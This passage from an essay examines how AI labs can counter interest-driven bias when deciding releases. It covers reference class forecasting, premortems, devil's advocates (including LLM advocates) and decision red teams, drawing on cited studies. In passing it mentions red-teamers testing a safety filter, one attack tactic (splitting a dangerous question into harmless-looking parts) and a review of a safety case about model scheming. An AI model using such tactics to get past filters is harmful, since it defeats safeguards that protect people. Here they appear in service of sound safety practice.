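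The evidence on decisions is thinner and less favorable. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. With reference class forecasts, the bank would have turned down some dams that lost money but also some that were worth building, and the portfolio as a whole would have done no better. This was a calculation about dams already built, not a trial. But it shows how a correct average uplift can lead to bad choices, because adding the same percentage to every dam makes them all look worse without helping anyone tell the good ones from the bad.

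### When planners have reason to understate

Kahneman and Tversky designed the outside view for people who want to be right. Flyvbjerg distinguishes these people's honest optimism from what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately understate costs to win approval. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) recommends reference class forecasting to managers who want accurate estimates, rather than those who use optimistic ones to get projects started. Kahneman was more hopeful, telling Park that the method should reduce both problems as long as an independent agency does the checking.

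Interest-driven belief falls between these two categories. Reference class forecasting leaves planners several judgments to make, and a planner can make every one of them in the project's favor without feeling dishonest.

The choice of class is the easiest part of the estimate to bias. Suppose the safeguard team excludes the three slowest of its twelve cases because one lost its lead engineer, one depended on a bad supplier, and one changed its goals halfway through. Each reason may be true. With nine cases left, the median falls from 13.5 weeks to 12, and the 80% figure from 20 weeks to 15. But engineers will leave and goals will change on future projects too, and the class is supposed to reflect that. The team probably didn't look as hard for lucky breaks that would justify excluding the three fastest.

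A team can also reject the whole class by calling its project unique. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that people who know a case in detail, or are deeply involved in it, find it harder to see that other cases are relevant, and this describes everyone on the team. It helps to ask what the earlier teams thought at the same stage. If they also believed their projects were special, that belief is common in the class and doesn't justify leaving it.

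Some projects do differ from others in their class, and Transport Infrastructure Ireland allows for this if planners have hard evidence. In one of its worked examples, the estimate from similar projects is €51.6 million for a road, while the project's own risk analysis gives €59.5 million. The planners use the higher figure because the road has two significant bridges and stretches of extremely poor ground. In another example, the estimate from similar projects is the higher one, and the planners keep it because they have no evidence that their road is less risky than the others. In both cases, the planners choose the higher cost. A manager has reason to be much more suspicious of a team that always cites special circumstances to justify an earlier completion date.

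The third way around the method is to lower the estimate before anyone applies the uplift. If the safeguard team knows that someone will multiply its plan by 1.35, it can submit a plan of 7.4 weeks and still get its original 10 weeks. Cantarelli and colleagues cite warnings about this from several studies. If the habit spreads, later projects will overrun their lowered plans by more, the uplift will rise, and teams will have to cut their plans further to offset it.

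Most of the protections separate the people who want the result from the people who make these judgments:

- Someone outside the team writes down which cases belong in the class before seeing how they turned out.
- Anyone who excludes a case gives the reason, and the forecast appears both with and without it.
- One group makes the base estimate and another applies the uplift, as Cantarelli and colleagues recommend. The second group also checks the assumptions behind the base estimate.
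- The company keeps every version of the plan, so that a reviewer can see whether a 10-week job became a 7-week job once the team heard about the uplift.
- Someone other than the project leader controls the extra time or money. Otherwise the team may simply use it up, and the larger plan becomes the new minimum.

### Questions an AI lab can and can't answer this way

Deadlines for safeguards are a good place to start, because labs build many safeguards and can record both the planned and the actual dates. Safeguards differ a great deal, but Kahneman and Tversky suggest that projects with little in common in absolute cost may still be comparable in the percentage by which they overran, since that depends on how realistic people are when they plan. A lab can therefore put a new classifier and a new security system in the same class, at least until it has enough cases to see whether the two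 kinds overrun differently.

The lab can also check its records for how long each round of safety tests took compared with the plan, and how often the release date stayed the same when tests ran late. If testers usually lose a third of their time to late access, they will probably have only two weeks of a planned three.

Commitments are harder to count. A lab can list its dated public promises and work out what share it kept, but many easy promises can hide how often it kept the hard ones. If a lab has kept 18 of its 20 promises, but only one of the three that would have delayed a product, then one in three is a better starting estimate than 90% for a new promise of that kind. Three cases are very few, so the lab could also count similar promises by other companies, such as Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause.

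The probability of a first catastrophe can't be estimated from any record. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some questions are essentially unique, and gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example. Flyvbjerg also concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose a lab has released 30 models without a disaster. Even if every release carried the same independent risk, that risk could be almost 10% and the lab would still have a clean record one time in twenty. And the risks are not the same, because people worry about the next model for abilities that earlier models lacked.

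Parts of the question may still have a record of similar cases. A lab can count how often outsiders broke a safeguard that had passed its internal tests, or measure how long it took to withdraw a faulty model. Its risk report could use those numbers, as long as it marks which of its figures come from a record and which from somebody's judgment. A well-documented failure rate for filters doesn't make a guess about the resulting harm any more reliable.

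### When several classes disagree

Most cases belong to more than one class. Kahneman and Tversky use the example of a new book, which a publisher could compare with the author's other books, with books on the same topic, or with hardcover novels in general. The broadest class has the most cases, but they may have little in common with the new book. The author's earlier books are a more natural comparison, but there may be only a few, and the new one could sell far more or far less than any of them.

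The 10-week safeguard could belong with the company's own twelve projects or with IT projects more generally. Oxford Global Projects gives schedule overruns for IT projects worldwide and for British ones alone, and they differ widely:

| Class | Cases | 50% certainty | 80% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's safeguards (invented) | 12 | 13.5 weeks | 20 weeks |
| IT projects worldwide | 1,318 | 10 weeks | 15.8 weeks |
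| British IT projects | 36 | 15.1 weeks | 24 weeks |

A team that wants an early release will find good reasons to prefer the worldwide class, which is by far the largest. A cautious colleague can reply that the company's own projects are the most similar. Both arguments are reasonable, so the company should list its candidate classes before anyone calculates the results.

The disagreement may not affect the decision. If the release is 26 weeks away, all three classes give at least an 80% chance that the safeguard will be ready. If it is 18 weeks away, only the worldwide class does, and the company has to choose which class to rely on. It can check which one would have best forecast its last several safeguards, using only the information available at the time. If it has too few cases for that, it should show the decision-maker all three dates instead of an average that hides the conflict.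 Anyone who wants to rely on the most favorable class should have to explain why it fits better. If they can't, the company can plan for 24 weeks, or keep the 18-week date and write down now that it will postpone the release if the safeguard isn't ready.

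## Asking decision-makers to look for faults in their own case

Someone still has to interpret a forecast or a record of past projects, and in most organizations that person has a stake in the answer. The cheapest remedies leave the decision with the same people and have them look for faults in their own reasoning. Five are common:

- **A warning.** Someone tells the group about the bias or reminds them to be neutral. This takes a minute.
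- **Listing weaknesses.** Each person writes down the weak points in the case for the option they favor, and only then gives an estimate.
- **Arguing the opposite.** Each person assumes that their conclusion is wrong and explains why. A team can also go through its test results and ask whether it would have trusted the same test if the result had gone the other way.
- **The premortem.** The group imagines that the plan has already failed and explains the failure.
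- **Training.** Staff practice spotting biases in invented problems and get feedback on their answers.

These remedies appeal to busy companies because they need no outsiders and take no power away from anyone.

### The weaknesses experiment

Babcock and colleagues tested the second remedy on 49 pairs of MBA students, using the lawsuit over the motorcycle accident. After the students had read the file, the researchers told those in 23 of the pairs that people in a dispute often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. They asked these students to list the weaknesses in theirs. All the students then guessed the award and negotiated as usual.

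One of the 23 pairs who made the list (4%) failed to settle, compared with 9 of the 26 pairs (35%) who did not make one. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 with the list and $21,783 without it. Legal fees were about half as high with the list, at $13,478 compared with $27,308. Within the game, the exercise had effects at all four levels: the students considered more, judged with less slant, made different decisions and saved money.

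In earlier work, the researchers had found that a warning alone changed nothing. They concluded that people neglect or discount the evidence against their side unless they deliberately concentrate on it.

The experiment was small, however. The difference in settlement rates rests on ten failed negotiations, and the margin of error on the remaining gap runs from below zero to more than $16,000. The instructions, reprinted in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019), not only asked students for a list but also stated that plaintiffs' answers in earlier experiments had typically been $20,000 higher than defendants'. Some students may simply have adjusted their guesses by part of that amount. No group received this information without also making a list, so the results can't show how much the list itself contributed.

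### Law students and lawyers

Stark and Milyavsky gave the same case to 468 law students at twelve American schools, who acted as the parties' lawyers. The researchers raised all the sums of money by half to allow for inflation. They cut one sentence from the instructions because they thought it too suggestive, but kept the warning along with the list. They also asked the students separately what the judge would award and what settlement would be fair regardless of the judge.

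| Gap between the two sides | Without a list | With a list |
|---|---|---|
| MBA students, judge's award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Law students, judge's award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Law students, fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

The law students who made a list no longer disagreed systematically about what the judge would decide. That gap had been fairly small already, and by a rough calculation from the published figures, the change is just short of significant at the usual 5% level. Their disagreement about what was fair hardly changed. Stark and Milyavsky read the lists and found most of them sensible, so carelessness doesn't explain this. A student could note that the client had waited months to see a doctor, lower their guess about the judge's decision, and still think the client deserved just as much.

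If this carries over to AI companies, staff who list the weaknesses in their case for a release may forecast test results more accurately and still be as biased as before about what risk to accept. Predicting whether outside testers will get past a filter in 200 hours is like the question about the judge, because somebody will find out the answer. The question of whether the remaining risk is acceptable is more like the one about fairness.

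Other studies of legal advisers are less favorable. In *Can you trust your lawyer's call?* (Jeklic, 2023), 166 people each advised one side of a dispute. Claimants' advisers expected awards 69% higher than defendants' advisers did, and both groups found the arguments for their own side 30% more convincing. Jeklic tried three remedies: a warning about the bias, considering the other side's perspective, and "dialectical bootstrapping", in which people make a second estimate assuming the first was wrong, then combine the two. These reduced the bias without removing it, a second-level effect.

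Spamann's reminder to stay neutral had no clear effect even at that level, though it made students on both sides more likely to predict a win for the petitioner. Spamann suggests that the reminder may have moved their predictions toward even odds, which would make people more cautious but not less partisan.

Spamann also describes a study by Eigen and Listokin of students in moot court competitions, where they argue an invented appeal. The typical student had spent more than 30 hours on the case over several weeks, yet on average each side believed it had the better legal argument. Eigen and Listokin weren't testing a remedy, but the result is discouraging because advocates have to prepare for the other side's best points. Studying a weakness in order to answer it may do little to improve someone's judgment of how serious it is.

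The least encouraging result comes from a study of practicing lawyers who predicted the outcomes of their own cases. According to Stark and Milyavsky, the researchers could not reproduce the benefit seen in the MBA students. They suggested that people resist such exercises more when they are more invested in a real case. The lawyers were probably closer to the position of a product team before a launch than any of the students were.

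### Why the results differ

Sample size is probably part of the explanation. A small experiment can detect only a large effect, so the small experiments that report success tend to overstate the effect. The bias was also larger among the MBA students. Without a list, the gap was 0.76 standard deviations for them and 0.24 for the law students, so the law students had less bias to remove.

The MBA students played the parties themselves, while most of the later participants were advisers. Someone arguing for a client may think differently from someone whose own money is at stake. This difference can't be the whole explanation, though, because Stark and Milyavsky's students were advisers too, and the list still seems to have helped them predict the award.

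The type of question may also matter. The motorcycle case depended on facts, such as whether the driver had drunk too much, while Spamann's students argued about how to read the law on insider trading. A skilled advocate may find it easier to explain away an awkward precedent than a missing witness. But Spamann's students got only a reminder, so nobody knows whether a list would have helped them.

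No study changed one of these features while holding the others fixed, but people seem to benefit more from a specific written task than from general advice. In research that Stark and Milyavsky review, telling people to weigh the evidence fairly did not reduce bias, but having them consider the opposite did. Considering the opposite also made MBA students less overconfident in predicting how many job offers they would get and when. Those students had a personal interest in the answer, though no employer was encouraging them to be optimistic.

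A related method is to have people estimate each component of a probability separately and then see what their estimates imply together. In an experiment by Schweizer, cited by Spamann, this removed the bias among participants who weren't lawyers. A safety team could separately estimate how likely someone is to attempt an attack, how likely the filter is to fail, and how likely the answers are to be useful to the attacker, before anyone says whether the model seems safe.

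### Training

The best-known evidence for training comes from a study of 290 business students in Paris, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019). The students had signed up to play a detective game for 80 to 100 minutes. They made judgments that tend to bring out confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already thinks, and then got feedback on their mistakes. They played either before or after working on a business case in one of their regular classes, depending on the session they had chosen. Nobody told them that the game and the case were connected.

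The researchers used a case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after taking off in cold weather. Each student had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race on a cold day. The payoffs favored racing, but anyone who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail. Of the untrained students, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the trained ones. That made the trained students 19% less likely to choose the inferior option. (Some copies of the article print 29%, which doesn't match these rates.)

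This is an effect at the third level, a different decision, although only in a case exercise. Sellier and colleagues did not assign the sessions at random, so better decision-makers may have signed up for earlier ones. The difference persisted when they adjusted for grades, and when they compared only students who had played the game within a day before or after the case.

A bigger problem for a company is that the students had no stake in the race. They leaned toward racing because of how the case was written, and changing their minds would not have hurt their careers. The training might have less effect on a manager who has a reason to distrust the second graph. Most of the trained students chose to race even without such a reason.

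In trials, training has had a small benefit. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. The average improvement was about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to put the typical trained student ahead of roughly 60% of untrained ones. Every trial had possible flaws in its methods, and it is unclear whether the students made better decisions outside the classroom.

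Longer courses may do better. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop, 2026) reports much larger reductions in several biases after a semester of training, some lasting up to 16 months. The comparison group took philosophy classes without the training. A lab could consider such a course for people who will assess risks for years, but it takes too long to help with next month's release.

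Professionals can also score better on bias tests after training. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave a session of about 40 minutes to analysts who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government. The analysts showed less confirmation bias on a questionnaire after the session than on one before it, including on questions about national risks. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the first questionnaire. The researchers also did not check whether the analysts' real risk estimates changed. After the session, the analysts still considered themselves less biased than the average person.

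### Premortems

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem for teams that are about to carry out a plan. Klein (2003), in *The Pre-Mortem*, allows about an hour for it. In the usual version:

1. The team makes sure that everyone knows the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed completely.
3. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness.
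4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason at a time until the group has heard them all.
5. The manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Because the leader has already declared the plan a failure, a junior engineer can name a cause without seeming disloyal. Klein's 2007 article *Performing a project premortem* describes a military software project in which a previously silent team member warned that the program would run badly on laptops in the field. The developers had a faster method that they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it. The team therefore changed its decision, which is the third level of effect, but Klein invented the method and chose the example himself.

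In *The premortem*, Collins calls the academic literature on the method thin. Klein's article cites a 1989 experiment as showing that people are 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for future outcomes when they imagine that the event has already happened. Collins points out that the participants produced about 30% more reasons, and that the researchers did not assess their quality. Producing more reasons is an effect at the first level.

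Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* compared the quality of the ideas produced by premortems and brainstorming. According to Collins, 101 experienced program managers and engineers worked in small teams and had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. A panel of experts judged their work without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to spot serious problems that had gone unnoticed in the real project behind the exercise. This is still the first level, since nobody had to delay or pay for anything.

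In a study of 178 students, which Collins also describes, Veinott and colleagues found that a premortem lowered confidence in a flu lockdown plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop among 53 students judging a university's response to a security breach. In a second experiment with 43 students, those who did a premortem alone lost about as much confidence as those who did it in groups.

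Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and neither plan had an outcome to check their confidence against. These studies therefore do not show that judgment became more accurate. In the flu study, the premortem group also regained the most confidence once the students had thought of solutions. A product team could likewise regain its confidence by proposing fixes that nobody has tested.

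The largest set of experiments, reported in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), points to another problem. The 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined succeeding, but they more often blamed causes outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely to act to improve their results. Teams may behave differently from individuals doing small personal tasks, but a lab's staff could easily blame an imagined disaster on a competitor's recklessness instead of their own decision to shorten the tests.

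Organizations that use premortems tend to report how many risks they find. EFCOG, an association of contractors to the US Department of Energy, recommends the method after reviewing almost eight years of use, during which teams identified up to 60 risks in about half a day. That is efficient, but a manager with 60 risks can easily deal with the 50 simplest and leave the one that would delay the project.

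Kahneman guessed that a premortem on a plan about to be adopted would generally lead to useful adjustments but would not cause anyone to abandon the plan (quoted in Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem*, 2017). If he is right, premortems are better suited to improving a plan than to deciding whether to adopt it.

### When an AI lab should spend the hour

Each of these exercises takes only an hour, so a lab doesn't need strong evidence to try one. It should hold the exercise while the test plan and the release date can still change. The Alliance for Decision Education also places the premortem at the beginning of a project or decision. In the example of the June release, the team could meet before the outside testers start work on the filter. If someone suggests that attackers might split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, the testers can try it, and their result will be harder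 to dismiss than a colleague's worry.

The team could combine the list of weaknesses with the premortem:

1. Each person privately writes down the probability that the testers will get past the filter.
2. Each person lists the weaknesses in the case for the filter and the most likely causes of an imagined failure. For any cause outside the company's control, they add something the company could have done about it.
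3. Someone who is not working on the release collects the lists and reads them out without names.
4. Each person privately writes a second probability, before anyone proposes a fix.
5. For every serious item, the person in charge records a new test, a change to the plan, or a reason for doing nothing.

Leaving out the names matters because employees have more to lose than the MBA students did. The students could be frank without risk because neither the opponent nor the judge saw their lists. The second probability comes before the fixes because untested fixes shouldn't make people feel safer.

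A reviewer can use this record to see which levels the exercise affected. New items on the list are an effect at the first level, and a later release date is an effect at the third. An effect at the second level takes longer to establish. Suppose the team's average estimate that the testers will get through the filter rises from 10% to 25%, and they do get through. The Brier score for the average estimate improves from 0.81 to 0.56, but it would also have improved if the team had merely become more pessimistic. To tell the difference, the lab would need to compare the first and second estimates over many tests, including ones in which the filter stopped the testers.

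A lab should not rely on these exercises to show that its interests haven't distorted its conclusions, because the people doing them still have those interests. If a lab writes in a risk report that staff held a premortem and dealt with every problem they found, readers still don't know whether the staff missed any problems or whether the fixes worked. The exercises are also a poor basis for deciding how much risk is acceptable, given how little the law students' views of fairness changed. For that decision, the lab needs a rule it wrote before the test or a judgment from people with less at stake.

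A meeting to look for faults can still be useful after executives have announced a release date, since the team may find one it can fix in time. But if nobody at the meeting can postpone the release, the lab shouldn't count the meeting as a check on whether to go ahead.

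## Appointing critics: devil's advocates and red teams

A team that looks for faults in its own plan also decides which of those faults matter. A manager who suspects that the team will go easy on itself can assign someone else to criticize the plan. The simplest option is a devil's advocate, a group member who has to argue against the favored option whatever their own view. A more expensive option is a decision red team, a separate group that attacks the organization's plan or argument. In both cases the original decision-makers still decide, so the critics have an effect only if they change those people's minds or force them to answer the criticism.

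### How to run a devil's advocate

For the June release, the manager in charge of the decision could proceed like this:

1. Choose someone who understands the filter well enough to attack it, and whose next promotion doesn't depend on the head of the release team.
2. Appoint them several days before the meeting, and hand over the full test results as well as the summary.
3. Ask for a written critique of the few assumptions that the plan most depends on. Colleagues find it easy to ignore a critic who objects to everything.
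4. Tell everyone about the role, so that nobody mistakes the criticism for disloyalty.
5. Let the advocate speak before senior people give their views.
6. Write down the group's answer to each objection, and let the advocate reply.
7. Give the role to someone else after a few decisions.

Rotating the devil's advocate role matters because colleagues learn to discount a permanent critic and the role can make someone unpopular. But people don't get good at the role if it changes hands at every meeting, so it makes sense to leave each person in it for three or four decisions.

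Dialectical inquiry goes further by having the critics develop their own plan. One group writes a recommendation and lists its assumptions. A rival group starts from opposite assumptions and builds the most plausible alternative it can. The two groups then debate which assumptions to keep before writing a joint recommendation. Suppose the release team assumes that the outside testers are as skilled as real attackers and that customers will leave if the model is late. The rival group would assume that real attackers are more patient than the testers and that most customers would wait until August. It might propose giving the model to a few hundred vetted customers first. A devil's advocate could have raised both doubts, but the executives would still have had only one plan to consider.

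Both methods seem to be better than no challenge. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, which combined earlier experiments and found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, add that both methods had improved on approaches in which an expert gives advice and nobody argues. The absence of challenge is a weak standard of comparison, though many executive meetings may work that way.

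The evidence doesn't clearly favor either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish their plans. In an earlier experiment with MBA students, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that dialectical inquiry produced the better assumptions. Both methods led to better recommendations than an ordinary search for consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together. A lab can therefore choose on practical grounds. Dialectical inquiry needs twice as many people, and is worth the extra people mainly when a realistic alternative exists that nobody has worked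 out.

### Whether the critic has to mean it

A devil's advocate who privately supports a plan gives the group the same arguments against it as a real opponent would. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether those arguments have the same effect.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes their first experiment. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments that seemed to come from other group members, though the researchers had written them in advance. Two of these members agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups another member, B, argued for a high award. Some participants believed this was B's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same either way. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts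 about the case.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the view they already held. This is a bad result for anyone using the method against interest-driven belief, because a product team could leave the meeting with better answers to every objection but no more doubt about its view.

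One possible explanation was that participants didn't know what the advocate really thought. In their next experiment, Nemeth and colleagues therefore compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose opinion matched the assigned position, one whose opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion was unknown. They also counted and graded participants' solutions. The real dissenter did better than all three advocates, including the one known to believe what they were arguing. Labeling someone a devil's advocate seems to weaken their challenge. Nemeth says in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that real disagreement stimulates people's thinking, whereas they can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

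These experiments measured thoughts and solutions, the first level of effect. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) moved closer to the second by examining what information groups chose to read. In that experiment, 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies worked in groups of three. In some groups all three people favored the same option beforehand, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Half the conditions also included a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the advocate to reduce confirmation bias in what the groups read, partly because groups with real disagreement were less confident.

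### Does real disagreement lead to better decisions?

The most detailed answer comes from Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. They asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good points and six bad ones. Each student saw only part of this information. For each weaker candidate, they saw all four good points but only two of the bad ones. For Candidate C, they saw all three bad points but only three of the good ones. The students therefore tended to start out favoring a weaker candidate, and could discover their mistake only by sharing what they had read.

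The researchers asked each student for a preference and then put the groups together accordingly:

| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three favored the same weaker candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and nobody favored the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one person favored the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| All three had seen the complete file | 19 | 100% |

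Disagreement helped even when everybody was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for unanimous groups, and mentioned 71% of the information, compared with 54%. In one unanimous group, members only told each other which candidate they liked and mentioned none of the information.

Most AI labs could easily end up like those unanimous groups. If a security engineer, a tester and a policy specialist each know of a different weakness in a filter, each may favor the release because one weakness seems tolerable. They will learn that there are three only if something keeps the discussion going.

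The benefit of being wrong in different ways is the less certain part of the result. If one more of the unanimous groups had chosen Candidate C, the difference between 7% and 26% would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. A 1985 experiment, which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues discuss, found no such benefit. The 62% is also hard to interpret, because the researchers could not assign students to favor Candidate C and had to use the few who did so on their own. Those students may have been better judges of pilots.

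More discussion does not by itself improve a group's decisions. In *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, Klocke (2007) taught groups about typical mistakes in group discussion and had them do an exercise that demonstrated one. The trained groups discussed more information and were less inclined to defend their first preferences, but their decisions were no better. Among untrained groups, those that disagreed at the start made better decisions. Decision quality was related to how individual members judged the information, not to how the group discussed it.

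An assigned critic can still improve a decision. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) gave each team member a critical clue and found that teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that simply talked. The method also caused more personal friction, which may make a decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues recommend it only for teams already used to constructive criticism, and warn that it may help less when the clues are harder to put together. De Dreu and Weingart report that the benefit of disagreement disappears quickly as conflict intensifies.

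Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, tested genuine disagreement combined with a devil's advocate. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options, a setting in which people often keep putting money into a losing option. Groups were less inclined to do so when their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate.

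These findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the favorable results for devil's advocates come from comparisons with no criticism, and the unfavorable ones from comparisons with real opponents. The kind of problem also matters. When members know different facts and have no reason to hide them, an assigned critic can bring the facts out, as can almost anything else that delays agreement. When everyone has heard the facts and still prefers the same answer, the critic has to make people take an unwelcome argument seriously, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that role-play is bad at this. In mixed groups, the role may make it more acceptable for a member to say what they already think, though Greitemeyer and colleagues' result doesn't establish that this is why it helps.

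Interest-driven belief is mostly the harder kind of problem, and the experiments provide little evidence about it. The students who chose a pilot received nine euros whatever they decided, plus a chance to win a music voucher if they chose correctly, so they had a reason to be right but not to prefer any candidate. Greitemeyer and colleagues came closer to testing interest-driven belief, since someone who has put money into a losing option would like to believe that it will recover, but nobody's career or bonus was at stake in their work either.

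A manager who knows of a real opponent should therefore invite that person to speak in their own name, provided the company can protect them from the consequences. Calling them the devil's advocate could make their views easier to dismiss, so someone else can take that role. A team with no opponents has better reason to look for a critic in another department than to pick one of its own supporters.

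### Language models as the advocate

When a language model plays devil's advocate, no group member has to risk their career or friendships by taking the role. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 48 people in Korea worked online in groups of four. The researchers made three members of each group "seniors" and the fourth a "junior", and told the seniors that they could decide whether the junior received a bonus. They also gave the junior different background information, to give them a reason to disagree. Each group had two tasks, choosing whom to promote and choosing which company to sign a contract with. The group did one task without AI and the other with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which read the chat and argued against the emerging consensus after about every eight messages.

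People were more satisfied with the discussion and the decision when the model took part, and the juniors' ratings improved the most. The work felt only slightly harder. But the experiment had only twelve groups, and it doesn't show that they decided better, because the options had no correct answer and the participants rated the quality of their own decisions.

Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, did have a standard for good decisions. Groups received recommendations from an AI system, some of which were wrong. A language model that argued against the recommendations showed some promise in helping groups follow the correct ones and reject the wrong ones. This is a third-level effect, although again on a task in which nobody had an interest to protect.

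Both experiments used models that are now well behind the best available. A current model could read every test log for a release and write a detailed critique in minutes, and it may find errors that a busy colleague would miss. Nemeth's objection probably still applies, because everyone knows that somebody instructed the model to disagree, but it matters less for factual errors. If the critique identifies two tables in a safety report that contradict each other, readers can check the tables even if they doubt that the critique is sincere.

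A lab has a further problem if it uses its own model to attack the argument for releasing that model or its successor. The lab decides how the model behaves, writes the instructions and chooses which criticisms to pass on. It could reduce these problems by also giving the same files to a competitor's model, where confidentiality allows, and by keeping every critique, so that a manager can't ask repeatedly until the model produces a mild one and then discard the rest.

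### Red teams that attack a decision

At AI labs, "red team" usually means people who try to make a model misbehave. They can show that a filter fails. A decision red team challenges the company's reasoning, since a company can have excellent product testers and still draw the wrong conclusion from their results. It would ask whether the filter test resembles a real attack, whether the release would still be sensible if the test had missed something, and why the company chose June for it.

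The company has to decide whom the red team reports to before anyone starts work. If the team reports to the head of the release, that person can soften its findings or postpone them. The team should report to whoever makes the final decision. If that person is also the plan's strongest supporter, the team should send its report to the board at the same time.

A red team can be too independent. The Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, warned in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) that a team could be captured by the organization it was supposed to challenge, but also that it could be so far from the decision that nobody listened. The board added that a team that leaked its findings would lose the managers' trust. These warnings came from experience, not measurement, but they describe a real difficulty, since the people who know a project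 best usually work on it. The best compromise may be a mixed team, with a few specialists from elsewhere in the company and one person who knows the project but doesn't answer to its leader.

A red team needs the original data, the right to question staff and enough time to do both. If it sees only the finished argument, it can find gaps in the logic but not evidence that somebody left out. It should also write down its own view before it reads the official one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team of six who reviewed a Google DeepMind safety argument, recommends that reviewers first make their own assessment of how harm could occur and how strong the evidence is. That keeps the developer, or a persuasive fellow reviewer, from influencing them too early.

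Timing is also a compromise. A red team needs an argument to criticize, which a project doesn't have in its first week, but its objections come too late if the launch has already been announced. A sensible arrangement is for the red team to comment on the test plan before results exist, and again on the draft case for release, with at least two weeks left to act on what it finds.

The requirement that costs managers the most is a duty to answer in writing. For every serious finding, the person making the decision says before the release whether they accept it, and why. They remain free to reject it. For the filter, the record might look like this:

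| Finding | Answer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The testers had 200 hours, but attackers will have months | Accepted | Testing continues after release, with a written rule for withdrawing the model |
| The team that built the filter also chose the test questions | Accepted | Outsiders write 20 new questions, and the release waits for the results |
| Nobody tried to get past the filter in other languages | Rejected: testers did so in March | The red team checks the March records |

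The middle row is the most informative because accepting that finding delays the release. A reviewer can check whether a red team has any influence by counting the accepted findings that delayed the company's work or cost it money. If managers accept thirty findings and all of them concern wording, the team has reached only the first level of effect.

### Evidence from intelligence and the military

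Intelligence agencies have used devil's advocates and red teams for decades but have rarely checked whether they work. Both belong to a family of methods called structured analytic techniques. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that American agencies had no systematic way of evaluating these techniques. In a small sample of intelligence reports, those that used the techniques covered a wider range of outcomes, which is again a first-level effect.

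Researchers have run controlled trials of a related technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, compares each piece of evidence with all of them, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. Much like an appointed critic, the technique is meant to reduce confirmation bias.

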